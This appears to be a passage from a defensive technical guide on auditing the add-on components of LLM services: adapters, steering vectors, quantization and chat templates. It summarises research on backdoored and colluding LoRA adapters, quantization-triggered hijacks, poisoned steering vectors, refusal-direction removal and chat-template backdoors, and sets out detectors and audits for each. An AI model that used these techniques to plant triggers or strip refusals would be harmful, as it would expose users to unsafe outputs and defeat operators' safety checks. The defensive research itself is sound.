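*Safety Offset Learning* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) explains the effect by how the training examples change the model's behaviour. An aligned model sometimes refuses a harmless prompt because it sounds dangerous. Training on a helpful answer to that prompt teaches the model to refuse less, and the change may spread to requests that it should refuse. In one comparison, a Llama model initially refused 91% of one set of harmless prompts and 94% of another. After training on ordinary answers to the first set, it failed to refuse 69% of a separate list of harmful requests, compared with 5% after training on the second. The paper's explanation is that the model could learn a narrow rule for the second set of prompts without changing its general habit of refusing.

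Wang, Hu and colleagues built these prompts deliberately, and they describe the damage from ordinary datasets in their tests as comparatively modest. Cao and colleagues found larger effects with different models and a different measure, so the size of the loss depends on the setting. Across nine versions of the data, the share of prompts that the model initially refused barely predicted how unsafe it became. Screening the training data therefore can't replace testing the finished adapter.

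The weakened models still contain the information they would need to refuse. Cao and colleagues trained a linear classifier on each original model's activations to separate harmful requests from harmless ones, then applied it unchanged to the 138 fine-tuned versions. It worked almost perfectly in all of them at the last token of the request. But at the last token of the chat template, just before the answer, it missed a median of 39% of harmful requests in the versions with weakened refusals. Operators who use such a classifier as a safety monitor should recalibrate it after loading an adapter and, on this evidence, read the activations at the end of the request.

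### The declared base and the size of the update

Before spending time on behavioural tests, an operator can rule out files that could never work as described. *Audit Before You Merge* combines the exact match between declared and actual base model with a check on how much the adapter changes. For each layer $\ell$, take the update $B_\ell A_\ell$ multiplied by its scaling factor $s$. The total size is

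$$\|\Delta\| = \sqrt{\sum_{\ell} \|s\,B_\ell A_\ell\|_F^2}$$

where $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The audit rejects an adapter if this total is 1.0 or less.

The researchers considered six public adapters for Llama-3.1, and two failed. One, a supposed coding specialist, had a total of 0.02, and adding it never changed the model's most probable next token on ten short prompts. A file like this would pass any safety test that the base model passes, but the operator would learn nothing from the result about a later, working version.

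The other adapter had a total of about 46. Its public page listed it for Llama-3.1, but its configuration file named Llama-3, an earlier model with the same architecture, so the file loaded without an error. When the researchers added it to a merge of four sound adapters, the score on school mathematics problems dropped from 61.5% to 38.1%. Checking the line of the configuration file that names the base model revealed the fault, but comparing outputs on the ten short prompts did not, because the adapter's effect there looked like that of a working adapter.

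An adapter's file size does not indicate how large a change it makes. In the same study, a 13 MB mathematics adapter had a total of 16.6, while a 105 MB coding adapter had a total of 1.7.

The researchers also searched Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, and audited 40 adapters from the results for a Llama model and 40 from the results for a Mistral model. Only six of the 80 passed. Of the 62 that loaded, 41 declared a different base model and 11 had almost no effect. A search result is therefore poor evidence that an adapter fits a particular model. The audit does not show that more than nine in ten public adapters are broken, since many of the mismatched ones probably work on the base they declare.

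These checks catch mistakes, but an attacker can pass them by naming the correct base model in the configuration file and training an update of normal size. *Audit Before You Merge* treats backdoors as a separate problem.

### Looking for hidden triggers

The operator should load each adapter by itself and repeat the safety tests that support the guarantee. This finds adapters that weaken refusal in general, like those of Cao and colleagues, but not adapters with a backdoor that the test prompts don't trigger.

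Lelle's experiments show that a backdoor can leave an adapter's accuracy on normal prompts unchanged. The attacker controls the adapter's training and publishes the result, but cannot change the base model or the service that uses it. The adapters are small guard classifiers that label prompts as harmless or as prompt injections. One adapter trained without poisoned data was 95.7% accurate on normal test prompts. Another, trained with 25 poisoned examples alongside 546 clean ones, was just as accurate on those prompts but labelled every injection that contained the trigger as harmless.

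Good benchmark scores and many downloads are not evidence that an adapter is safe, because a useful adapter may still be dangerous. In *LoRATK*, Liu, Zhong and colleagues (2025) showed that an attacker can train one backdoor adapter and merge it with many existing task adapters without further training. The merged adapters keep both the backdoor and the task skill, so people have a reason to download them. In *JailbreakLoRA*, Wei, Tang and colleagues (2026) trained adapters that remove a model's refusals when a trigger appears. They report an attack success rate 16.0% higher than earlier adapter attacks and task performance 16.5% better on average.

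To find backdoors without knowing the trigger, Lelle put a range of phrases in front of known injections and recorded how often each phrase made the classifier let the injections through. The method computes one statistic that is high when a single phrase stands out from the rest and another that is high when many phrases work. It helps that, as a side effect of training, a backdoor often responds to wording similar to its trigger. One group of adapters that had learned a trigger citing a particular technical standard also responded to 96% of injections that cited other documents in the same series, but to only 17% of those that cited similar documents from other organisations.

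The detector therefore depends on the choice of phrases. On 34 adapters, it separated poisoned from clean perfectly when some phrases resembled the trigger. When none did, it caught 83% to 87% of the poisoned adapters with no false alarms. The same thresholds also worked on a larger Qwen model and a small Llama model. With another trigger, made of common words, the backdoor responded to none of the other kinds of phrase in the standard set, and the statistic for detecting a single standout phrase failed completely.

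This test is easy on a classifier with two labels, because the tester knows which answer would be wrong. The legal adapter in the example writes free text, so the operator would have to add the phrases to the start of harmful requests and count refusals. Nobody can try every phrase, so a clean result only makes a backdoor less likely.

### Scanning the weights

A site that hosts many thousands of adapters may not be able to run them all. In *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of a backdoor in an adapter's weights. A backdoor often teaches one simple association between a trigger and a response, so they expected it to concentrate the weight update in a few directions. They measured this with singular values, which give the strength of a matrix's effect in each of its independent directions.

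Their detector examines the updates to four attention matrices in one late layer. For each update it calculates five statistics:

- the largest singular value
- the total size of the update
- the largest singular value's share of the sum of them all
- how evenly the strength is spread over the directions
- how many extreme entries the update has

A logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of these 20 numbers into a probability, then classifies the adapter as clean or poisoned. The researchers trained a separate detector for each of three model families, using 400 clean and 100 poisoned adapters per family. Each detector correctly classified all 50 new clean adapters and all 50 new poisoned ones from its family.

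The test produced no false alarms on 50 clean adapters, but the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 6% at 95% confidence, so a site with 10,000 clean adapters might wrongly flag nearly 600. The same calculation applies to missed backdoors. The poisoned test adapters also used the same two kinds of trigger as the training set, so the result provides little evidence about unfamiliar attacks.

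The method assumes that the attacker does not adapt to it. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues acknowledge that someone who knows about the detector could train a backdoor whose effect is spread over more directions. The attacker might also place the backdoor elsewhere in the network. The researchers found that clean and poisoned adapters were much harder to tell apart in early layers than in late ones. Their detector also does not examine the MLP weights, which Lelle found carried the backdoor in the adapters tested. Replacing the output of one MLP matrix in the middle and later layers cut the response to the trigger from 73% to 3%. Doing the same to one of the attention matrices made no meaningful difference.

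Lelle's own weight scan shows that such methods can transfer badly between model sizes. It scored each adapter only by how much update size varied between modules. The study measured accuracy as the probability that a poisoned adapter scores higher than a clean one, so 0.5 is guessing. That probability was 1.000 for a 1.5-billion-parameter model but 0.65 for a 7-billion-parameter model of the same family, because the random seed affected the larger model's weights more than the poisoning did. The test on the larger model had only four clean adapters, so the exact figure is uncertain, but the result rules out reusing the scan on a larger model without recalibrating it.

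*Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* reports a similar weakness in defences more generally. Li, Liu and colleagues paired attacks and defences from different stages of fine-tuning and found that a defence designed for one stage rarely worked against attacks from another. A weight scan is useful for deciding which adapters to reject or examine first, but a clean scan shouldn't count as evidence that the guarantee holds.

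### Adapters that are safe alone and unsafe together

When a service loads two adapters at once, it usually adds their updates:

$$W' = W + B_1A_1 + B_2A_2$$

Adding two adapters' weights together doesn't just add their effects on the model's behaviour, because a network is not a linear function of its weights. As a simplified example, suppose a model refuses as long as some internal score stays above zero, and the score for a harmful request is normally 1.0. If two adapters each lower the score by 0.6, the model still refuses with either one alone. With both, the score falls to −0.2 and the model complies.

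Ding (2026), in *Colluding LoRA*, built adapters that behave this way. The attacker uploads two or more of them to a public site and may recommend using them together, but cannot change the base model, the site's scanner or the user's software. In the main experiment, one adapter rewrote text in Shakespearean style and the other improved the model's mathematics, as advertised.

With Qwen2.5-7B, neither adapter alone produced a harmful answer to any of the AdvBench test requests. With both loaded, the attack success rate was 100% according to the judge model LlamaGuard 3 and 91.1% according to the HarmBench classifier. With both loaded on Llama3-8B, the rate was 98.2%. The attack didn't require a trigger or unusual wording in the requests. Success was lower on a harder set of requests, perhaps because Ding had trained the adapters on examples from AdvBench. Each adapter had less than 0.5%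 as many parameters as the model.

The usual checks on each adapter file alone did not detect the attack. General knowledge scores stayed close to the base model's. PEFTGuard, a detector trained on backdoored adapters but not on examples of this attack, classified both adapters as clean. SafeLoRA compares an update with the difference between an aligned and an unaligned model. It gave the two adapters scores between those of a clean adapter and a harmful one, without a clear gap.

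The failure depends on the particular pair, since loading either adapter with an unrelated coding adapter did not cause it. In the example, this attack is unlikely because the stranger who made the legal adapter has no control over the product adapter. It would be more plausible if the operator published the product adapter, since the stranger could then train against it, though Ding did not test this. Several adapters from one uploader are more suspect, and the operator should treat them as one component in the replacement test.

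Ding found that each adapter on its own made harmful answers somewhat more probable, although the model still refused. A test that measures the probability of a harmful answer, as well as whether the model gives one, might therefore detect an adapter that has reduced the safety margin. Nobody has shown that such a test would catch an attacker who tries to evade it.

The danger extends to merging whole models. In *When Safe Models Merge into Danger*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe models that are harmless separately but become severely misaligned when merged.

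A hosting site cannot test its way out of this problem. With 10,000 adapters, the number of pairs is

$$\binom{10{,}000}{2} = \frac{10{,}000 \times 9{,}999}{2} = 49{,}995{,}000.$$

If a safety test took one minute, one machine could test every adapter alone in a week but would need 95 years to test every pair. There are also about 167 billion groups of three.

An operator has a much smaller task, because a service runs only the combinations that its engineers choose. Twelve adapters can be combined in 4,095 ways, but a service that uses five of those combinations needs only five tests. The server must then block any unapproved combination, and the code that does this becomes part of the trusted base. The operator's standard safety test would expose the colluding adapters, because they respond to ordinary harmful requests, but it would miss a pair that also needs a trigger.

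The approved list has to record how strongly the service applies each adapter. *Audit Before You Merge* merged four sound adapters for Llama-3.1-8B. At full strength, the merge lowered the score on school mathematics problems from 70.7% without adapters to 60.3%, and the score on programming problems from 62.8% to 44.5%. At half strength, the mathematics score was 70.5%. These scores measure ability, but a change in strength could also affect refusals, so it requires a new test, as does a change of merging method. Some methods randomly drop part of each update, so the operator should test the exact weights produced by the merge.

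### The number format that the service uses

Operators often test an adapter on the full-precision base model and quantize the base only afterwards. If $Q(W)$ is the quantized matrix, the served layer is

$$Q(W) + BA = (W + BA) + \big(Q(W) - W\big).$$

The last term is the rounding error, which the full-precision test does not measure. Even a benign adapter can be sensitive to it. A published adapter that labels the sentiment of financial news had an F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms, of 95.6% at full precision. The score fell to about 79% under two of five common 4-bit quantization methods.

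*Hijacking a Trusted LLM in Real-World Quantized Deployments* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses that figure as a baseline for QHijack-LoRA, an attack that deliberately exploits the rounding error. Earlier attacks hid this kind of behaviour in whole models, but a QHijack-LoRA attacker controls only the adapter and doesn't know how the operator will quantize the base. The rounding error acts much like the second adapter in a colluding pair.

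The researchers attacked three kinds of decision. A moderation adapter labelled unsafe requests on a chosen topic as safe, a sentiment adapter labelled negative news as neutral, and a tool-calling adapter selected the wrong function. The table shows how often each attack succeeded. In the first column, the names listed after full precision are 4-bit methods.

| Base model | Moderation | Sentiment | Tool calling |
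|---|---|---|---|
| Full precision | 7.3% | 1.3% | 0% |
| NF4 | 70.7% | 99.7% | 96.8% |
| FP4 | 91.7% | 100% | 88.0% |
| RTN | 72.7% | 94.3% | 97.6% |
| AWQ | 94.0% | 98.7% | 92.8% |
| GPTQ | 47.7% | 100% | 96.8% |

At full precision, the attacked moderation adapter mislabelled 7.3% of the targeted requests, the same share as the original. Its weights also looked normal. The total size of its update was 14.85, compared with 14.82 for the original, and its largest singular value was the same to two decimal places.

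The attacker had prepared for these five methods, but other 4-bit tools also activated the attack, with success rates from 40% to 78%. At 8 bits, where the rounding error is smaller, the rates were 12% to 16%. Merging the adapter into the base model before quantizing was not a reliable defence either. The attack's success rate then ranged from 1.6% to 98.4%, depending on the task and method.

Li, Zhu and colleagues propose a paired audit. The operator gives the same labelled test inputs to the adapter on the full-precision base and on the quantized base, and sorts them into groups, such as safe and unsafe requests. For each group $c$, the audit calculates

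$$H_c = \frac{\text{inputs answered correctly at full precision and wrongly after quantization}}{\text{all inputs in the group}}$$

and rejects the adapter if any group exceeds a set tolerance. Corrections in the other direction don't offset new errors, so an unchanged average cannot hide a problem. The audit needs no knowledge of the attacker's target.

With 60 inputs per group, the audit rejected the attacked adapters 100% of the time in 14 of the 15 combinations of task and method, and 99% in the other. It never rejected the original adapters except with AWQ, where it rejected them 4% of the time for sentiment and 1% for tool calling. These percentages come from repeating the audit with 100 batches of inputs on one attacked and one original adapter per task. The choice of inputs therefore matters little, but the percentages are not detection rates across many adapters.

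The tolerances were also loose, at 12.5% for moderation and 50% for the other two tasks, so an attack on a narrow topic could stay below them. If only one in 20 of the unsafe test requests concerned that topic, $H_c$ could not rise above 5% even if the attack always worked. Operators should therefore divide the inputs by topic as well as by label. The paired audit identifies where a failure comes from, but operators still need the several thousand answers that a guarantee of one in 1,000 requires. They should collect these from the quantized pipeline, because the guarantee depends on the failure rate of the version that users receive.

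Retraining a failed adapter on the quantized base can repair it. Using up to 256 trusted examples per task, retraining cut the average attack success rate from 75% to 6% for moderation, from 99% to 0.5% for sentiment and from 94% to zero for tool calling. Halving the adapter's strength also helped, but the attack on sentiment still succeeded 30% of the time, and that adapter's F1 score fell by 22 points. Deleting the smallest 30% of the adapter's weights had little effect. These repairs targeted an attack that the researchers already understood. An operator who finds an unexplained failure in a stranger's adapter would be safer discarding it, since the same file may contain a trigger that no test has found.

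## Checking steering vectors

The formatting vector in the example pipeline only has to keep paragraphs short, but it is inside the trusted base because it changes the target model's activations directly. The operator should test it like an adapter, and can also measure how far the vector pushes the model away from refusing, which is harder to do for an adapter.

### How a vector changes the model

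To build a steering vector, an engineer collects texts that show the desired behaviour and texts that don't, such as the same questions with and without an instruction to keep paragraphs short. The model reads them all, and the engineer records its activations at one layer $\ell$. The vector is the difference between the two averages:

$$v = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} h_\ell(x_i^{+}) - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} h_\ell(x_i^{-})$$

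Here $h_\ell(x)$ is the activation at the last token of text $x$. At run time, the service adds $\alpha v$ to the layer's activation $h$, where $\alpha$ is the strength.

Now suppose the activation comes from a weight matrix $W$ and a bias $b$, which is a list of constants that the layer adds whatever its input. With the vector, the output is

$$(Wx + b) + \alpha v = Wx + (b + \alpha v),$$

so adding the vector has the same effect as changing the bias. *Inference-Time Intervention* (2023), which steers a model towards truthful answers, gives a formula for writing its vectors permanently into the biases, and its authors published a Llama 2 model edited in this way. The equivalence holds if the service adds the same vector at every token. Some services add it only while the model reads the prompt, or only for certain prompts, and no fixed bias can reproduce that.

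Small steering vectors can have large effects. In *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation*, Sinii, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2025) trained one vector for each layer and kept the original weights frozen. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the vectors contained about 131,000 numbers, or 0.002% of the model's parameter count. They raised its accuracy on school mathematics problems from 66.0% to 87.2%, the same as training all the weights. In every other comparison, the vectors came within seven points of full training or beat it.

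A steering vector should be checked as carefully as the weights, and it is easier to replace. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) notes, for a related edit, that changing activations at run time and changing the weights permanently have identical effects but belong to different threat models. An operator who checks only the weight file would not notice a new vector. The inventory should list the vector, its layer, its strength and the tokens at which the service adds it.

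### The refusal direction

The same subtraction can find a direction that controls refusal. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) subtracted the mean activation on 128 harmless instructions from the mean on 128 harmful ones. They did this at every layer and at several positions at the end of the chat template, then kept the direction that best controlled refusal on a separate set of prompts. They ran this search on 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters.

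Adding the resulting vector made the models refuse harmless requests. Gemma 7B, for example, declined to list the benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous. When the researchers removed this direction from activations throughout the network, the models largely stopped refusing harmful requests. The size of the effect sometimes depended on another component, the system prompt. After an equivalent change to its weights, Llama-2 7B gave harmful answers to 22.6% of test requests with its default system prompt and 79.9% without it. The system prompt made little difference to a Qwen model of the same size.

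Any other steering vector may overlap with the refusal direction $r$. The usual measure is the cosine of the angle between them:

$$\cos(v, r) = \frac{v \cdot r}{\|v\|\,\|r\|}$$

A vector with a positive cosine pushes the model towards refusing, and one with a negative cosine pushes it towards complying. Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions almost always have a cosine within 0.05 of zero, so even −0.2 is a substantial overlap.

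### Harm that nobody intended

*Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (Li, Fastowski and colleagues, 2026) audited vectors for traits and attitudes such as sycophancy, openness and self-awareness, none of which were designed to affect refusal. The audit covered six models from the Llama 2, Gemma and Qwen2.5 families, with 3 to 32 billion parameters. Each model received 100 harmful requests, either plain or inside one of two simple attack templates. One template forbade apologies and refusals, and the other required the model to begin its response with a set sentence.

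On plain requests, the vectors usually changed the attack success rate by less than 15 percentage points. With the attack templates, the vectors for some traits often raised it by more than 30 points. The largest increase was 57 points and the largest decrease was 50.

A vector's cosine with the refusal direction predicted its effect on attacks much better than its name did. Vectors for sycophancy and openness generally helped the attacks, as one might expect if they make a model more compliant, but a vector for coordinating with other AI systems made the attacks less successful. In five of the six models, the cosine explained 85% to 91% of the variation in how strongly the vectors affected attacks that dictated the first sentence, but in the smallest model it explained only 2%.

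The overlap also affected harmless requests. In the Qwen models, a self-awareness vector that pointed away from refusal reduced false refusals, while a vector for opposing LGBTQ rights pointed towards refusal and sharply increased them. An operator who measured only resistance to attacks would see the second vector as an improvement.

In *Steering Externalities*, Xiong, He and colleagues (2026) tested two vectors that a developer might well deploy, a compliance vector that made the model more willing to answer and a vector that made it reply in JSON. They built both from harmless data, then sent the steered models 400 harmful requests. The compliance vector raised the attack success rate of Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 2% to 38.5%, while its refusals of harmless requests fell only from 2% to zero. The JSON vector raised the attack success rate of Llama-2-7B-Chat from 0% to 11.5%, and the share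 of its answers in valid JSON from 61% to 74%.

The vectors also made a stronger, automated attack more effective. This attack, which rewrites each request until it works, succeeded 77% of the time against the unsteered Llama-2 model, 89% with the JSON vector, and 95% with the compliance vector.

The explanation again lies in the opening of the answer. Xiong and colleagues found that the predictions of the steered and unsteered models differed most in the first few tokens, where shallow alignment makes refusal most fragile. A model that starts its answer with a JSON bracket can no longer open with "I cannot", as it usually would when refusing. The vector for short paragraphs could have a similar effect if it changes how answers begin. Xiong and colleagues advise developers to treat a vector as a patch to the model's behaviour and to repeat the safety tests whenever the vector, its layer or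 its strength changes.

### Poisoned example texts

The operator in the example built its own vector, but others download theirs. Hugging Face hosts ready-made vectors for popular models, and llama.cpp, a program for running models locally, can apply one with a single command-line option.

*Steering Vectors are an Adversarial Attack Surface* (Aidakhmetov, Crisostomi and colleagues, 2026) studies an attacker who publishes example texts, a steering vector computed from them and a recommended strength. The attacker has a copy of the target model but cannot change the victim's copy. Before using the vector, the victim reads the texts, recomputes the vector from them and tries it on harmless prompts.

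The researchers attacked vectors for answering in Spanish, in French, in lower case and in bold. They tested each on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B, using 20 pairs of texts per vector. The attack replaced 4–6% of the tokens, mostly with related words, such as "describe" for "write", so that the resulting vector pointed away from refusal.

The poisoned vectors produced attack success rates of 20% to 55%, 19 to 51 points higher than clean vectors at the same strength. The largest increase was from 4% to 55%, with the lower-case vector for Llama. The poisoned vectors mostly kept their advertised effect. In six of the eight combinations of model and property, the share of harmless answers with the promised property changed by at most seven points, and in the other two it rose by more. The vector's length also stayed close to normal in seven combinations. The poisoned lower-case vector for Gemma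 would probably not have fooled anyone, because even the clean version worked only 14% of the time.

The researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to read the texts and look for harmful or tampered entries. It flagged all 128 harmful prompts in a control set but only 17 of the 960 poisoned texts. Eleven of the 17 were versions of one text about explaining a refrigerator to a ten-year-old, in which a substituted word happened to suggest a danger to children.

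Recomputing the vector did not reveal the attack, because the attacker had calculated it correctly from the published texts. A match proves that the vector came from those texts but not that the texts are harmless. Similarly, compiling source code and getting the same program as its publisher does not show that the code is safe. A digital signature shows who approved a file but not what the file does. To expose this attack by testing, the user has to try the vector on harmful requests as well as the harmless ones it was advertised for.

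### Measuring and removing the overlap

An operator who knows the refusal direction can also examine the vector itself and remove the suspicious part:

1. Estimate the refusal direction at the layer where the service adds the vector, using the operator's own harmful and harmless prompts. The adapters should be loaded, since they change the activations.
2. Scale the direction to length 1, which gives $\hat r$, and calculate its cosine with the vector $v$.
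3. Subtract the part of the vector that lies along the refusal direction:
$$v' = v - (v \cdot \hat r)\,\hat r$$
4. Test the service with $v'$ at the strength it will use. The tests should cover harmful requests, harmless requests and the advertised effect.

A two-dimensional example shows the arithmetic. Let $\hat r = (0.6, 0.8)$ and $v = (2, -4)$. Their product is $v \cdot \hat r = 1.2 - 3.2 = -2$, and $v$ has length 4.47, so the cosine is −0.45. Subtracting the projection gives

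$$v' = (2, -4) + 2\,(0.6, 0.8) = (3.2, -2.4).$$

Suppose a harmful request has the activation $h = (3, 4)$, and the model refuses whenever $h \cdot \hat r$ is above 4. Without steering, this score is 5 and the model refuses. Adding $v$ moves the activation to $(5, 0)$ and lowers the score to 3, so the model complies. Adding $v'$ instead moves the activation to $(6.2, 1.6)$, where the score is still 5 and the model refuses.

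This subtraction lowered the attack success rate of the poisoned vectors by 27 points on average and closed about 82% of the gap between poisoned and clean vectors. The share of harmless answers with the advertised property changed by at most nine points.

The cosine also works as a screen for poisoned vectors. The clean vectors had cosines within 0.10 of zero, while the average for each kind of poisoned vector lay between −0.22 and −0.59. Aidakhmetov and colleagues reran their strongest attack with a limit on the overlap, as an attacker might do to pass the screen. With a limit of 0.10, the attack succeeded 5.7% of the time, compared with 4.3% for the clean vector and 55% for the unrestricted attack. They ran this test for only one property on one 8-billion-parameter model. A limit of 0.10 may be too loose for larger models. In the audit of unintended harm, a difference of 0.1 in the cosine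 corresponded to about 19 points of attack success per unit of strength in the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, compared with about four in the 7-billion-parameter Llama model.

Subtraction worked much less well on the vectors in that audit. In the five larger models, it reduced the average change in attack success by only about 15% to 25%. For the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, for example, the average change under one attack template fell from 20.6 points to 17.4. The poisoning attack had been optimised against this one direction, so removing the direction reversed most of the attack's effect. An ordinary vector may also disturb refusal in other ways.

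Li and colleagues give two possible reasons. First, refusal may depend on several directions. In the two-dimensional example, suppose a second safety mechanism depends only on the vertical coordinate. For the harmful request, the corrected vector still lowers that coordinate from 4 to 1.6. Second, later layers may recreate the component that the operator removed as they process the activations. The cosine therefore helps in deciding which vectors to distrust, but subtracting the projection does not move a vector out of the trusted base.

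### Learning which direction to remove

Li and Kasneci (2026), in *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?*, search for a better direction to subtract. Their method, called CAST, starts with the steering vector and looks for the direction $\hat r$ whose removal does most to restore refusal:

$$\min_{\hat r}\ L_{\text{safety}} \quad \text{subject to} \quad L_{\text{effect}} \le \varepsilon, \qquad L_{\text{false refusal}} \le 0$$

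The first quantity measures how much less likely the steered model is than the unsteered one to produce typical refusal words on harmful prompts. The second measures how far the corrected vector departs from the original on prompts that call for the intended behaviour. The third measures any added tendency to refuse harmless prompts. During the search, the method automatically gives more weight to limits it is violating and less to those it already meets.

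The researchers tested vectors for corrigibility, power-seeking and self-awareness on three models. The table shows the attack success rate averaged over the three vectors and seven scenarios, one of which used plain harmful requests.

| Model | No vector | Original vector | Refusal direction removed | Learned direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 24.5% | 35.0% | 33.6% | 15.7% |
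| Qwen2.5-14B | 9.0% | 26.8% | 18.8% | 7.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.5% | 12.5% | 10.8% | 2.3% |

Some failures were much more severe than the averages. For the Llama model, the worst combination of vector and attack had a rate of 51.2% with the original vector and 51.4% after ordinary projection. Removing the learned direction lowered the worst rate to 8.3%. The method also worked against three automated attacks that the researchers had not used to learn the direction.

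On average, the corrected vectors kept 88% of their intended effect in the larger Qwen model and slightly strengthened it in the other two models. On harmless questions chosen to sound dangerous, the false-refusal rate was at most 3.2 percentage points above the unsteered model's. Both limits were needed for these results. Without them, the method raised the Llama model's false-refusal rate by about 50 percentage points in one test. Removing a second direction improved safety slightly in another test but reduced the intended effect by more than half.

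This is the better repair for a vector that an operator wants to keep, but it doesn't replace the safety tests. The Llama model's average rate was still 0.8 points higher than without a vector, and that increase alone would exceed a limit of one harmful answer in 1,000. The main experiments also used vectors built in good faith. An attacker who knew about the method might look for a vector whose harmful and useful parts are harder to separate.

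### Vectors that carry the guarantee

Some operators add a steering vector to make the model refuse more often. If the operator measured the guarantee with this vector switched on, the guarantee depends on the vector by design.

Adding the plain refusal vector to every request is too crude, as the yoga example suggests. Sheng, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaSteer*, replace the fixed vector with a matrix $\Delta$ that calculates a different vector for each activation:

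$$h' = h + \lambda \Delta h$$

The matrix is chosen so that $\Delta h$ is close to zero for harmless prompts and close to the refusal vector for malicious ones. It is restricted to respond only to directions in activation space that a sample of harmless prompts hardly uses. If harmless activations varied only horizontally, for example, the matrix would respond only to the vertical coordinate. Within that restriction, it is fitted by regression to turn the activations of malicious prompts into the refusal vector.

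The table compares the two approaches. The share of attacks blocked is an average over seven kinds of jailbreak. The usefulness score is an average over four benchmarks, which cover general instructions, harmless questions that sound dangerous, and two sets of mathematics problems.

| Model | Attacks blocked: no steering | Plain refusal vector | AlphaSteer | Usefulness: no steering | Plain refusal vector | AlphaSteer |
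|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48.0% | 100% | 91.9% | 67.1 | 29.1 | 67.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 20.6% | 100% | 97.3% | 77.6 | 19.7 | 75.9 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 24.7% | 99.4% | 98.2% | 63.8 | 2.4 | 62.4 |

An earlier method, which adds the refusal vector only when a prompt resembles known attacks, scored zero on both sets of mathematics problems with all three models. Sheng and colleagues think it misclassified the problems as malicious prompts. AlphaSteer avoids this for prompts like those in its harmless sample, so an operator should include examples of the service's real traffic in that sample. Sheng and colleagues say AlphaSteer's effectiveness on larger models and reasoning models is unknown. They also warn that someone could reverse the sign of the refusal vector to make jailbreaks easier. The configuration file that holds $\lambda$ therefore needs protection, as an adapter's configuration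 file does.

A defensive vector may also miss attacks that differ from those used to build it. *CounterSteer* (2026) uses steering to protect software agents from instructions planted in the documents they read. It withstood adaptive attackers who tried to make the agent use the wrong tool, but attackers who tried to change a detail of a legitimate action succeeded in 13 of 18 cases, with up to 24 attempts each. They succeeded most easily with bland wording that presented the change as a correction, whereas the researchers had fitted the vector to attacks written in an authoritative tone.

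Refusal plugins from strangers may also contain hidden functions. Yan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Steering for Safety, Hijacking for Profit*, audited eight open-source steering libraries and platforms. They found no signatures or file checks, no limits on which layers a plugin could change and no monitoring of what it did. To demonstrate the risk, they built a plugin that strengthened refusal more than comparable benign plugins did, but promoted a chosen brand when a user asked for a product recommendation, with a success rate of up to 97.8%. This plugin would pass a test on harmful requests, and a guarantee about harmful answers would still hold, but a guarantee of impartial recommendations would fail.

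The plugin contains program logic that chooses between two vectors, and many plugin formats can also run code as they load. An operator can block both by accepting only a plain list of numbers. A matrix like AlphaSteer's also consists only of numbers, but it can respond differently to different topics, so it gives its maker more power than a fixed vector. Yan and colleagues also propose a defence that suppresses abnormal changes to the activations at run time. This defence reduced the plugin's success rate by 80%.

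The operator also has to notice if a defensive vector disappears. A software update might drop it, or a server might start without finding the file. Users are unlikely to report the problem, because a method like AlphaSteer barely changes the answers to ordinary questions. Without the vector, the Qwen model in the table would block 21% of the attacks instead of 97%, while its usefulness score would rise slightly.

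The server should therefore refuse to start if the file is missing or differs from the approved version. It can also run a fixed attack prompt with steering on and off and compare the activations right after the steering step. The difference should be $\lambda \Delta h$, or $\alpha v$ for a fixed vector. The operator can also regularly send the service a few attacks that the model resists only with steering. For the Qwen model, nearly all typical attacks should fail while AlphaSteer is working, but only about two in ten if it is missing.

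Training the model to detect changes in its own steering is riskier. *Steering Awareness* (2025) describes an adapter that teaches a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model to do this. Even without steering, the adapted model complied with 23% of harmful requests, compared with 1% for the original, probably because fine-tuning often makes models refuse less.

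## Checking templates, tokenizers, number formats and samplers

Lists of model components often include only trained files and omit other parts that prepare the text the target model reads, set the precision of its arithmetic and pick each token of its answer. A bad replacement for any of these parts could break a guarantee about harmful answers, so they all belong in the trusted base. They are often easier to check than an adapter because the operator can usually compare them with a correct copy.

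### The chat template

The chat template receives a conversation as a list of messages, each with a role (system, user or assistant), and writes out each message with its markers. Most templates are programs in Jinja2, a language with loops, conditions and text functions. They need this logic because the layout varies, such as when a template has to list the tools that an agent can call. The same logic that checks whether the operator supplied tools can also check whether the user's message contains a certain phrase.

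GGUF, a common format for quantized models, stores the template in the same file as the weights. The template is in the file's metadata, usually under the name `tokenizer.chat_template`, along with the model's architecture and the tokenizer's configuration. Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates*, counted over 1.8 million GGUF files on Hugging Face in April 2026. Developers typically publish full-precision weights and leave others to make the GGUF versions, so an operator who trusts the developer may still be running a third party's template.

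Fogel and colleagues studied an attacker who changes the template in such a file and uploads the result. The attacker cannot change the weights, the training data or the victim's server. When the user's message contains a trigger phrase, the altered template adds a hidden instruction before the operator's system prompt. Otherwise it produces exactly the same text as the original.

The researchers tested 18 models from seven families, with 1 to 72 billion parameters, on 500 factual questions. With the original template and no trigger, the models answered 89.6% correctly on average. The trigger and the altered template each made little difference alone, but together they reduced accuracy to 14.8%, and the wrong answers were fluent and plausible. The size of the drop varied widely: accuracy fell from 97.2% to 0.2% for a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, but only from 90.0% to 67.6% for Qwen3-4B.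 Another hidden instruction made the models include the attacker's web address in about 90% of triggered answers and no untriggered ones. Results were similar with four serving programs (llama.cpp, Ollama, vLLM and SGLang), since each runs the template before the model.

Defences against planted instructions did little because they treat user messages and retrieved documents as suspect, while this instruction is in the system prompt. In one test of software agents, a defence reduced the attack's success rate from 83% to 36% but left the agent unable to complete any ordinary task.

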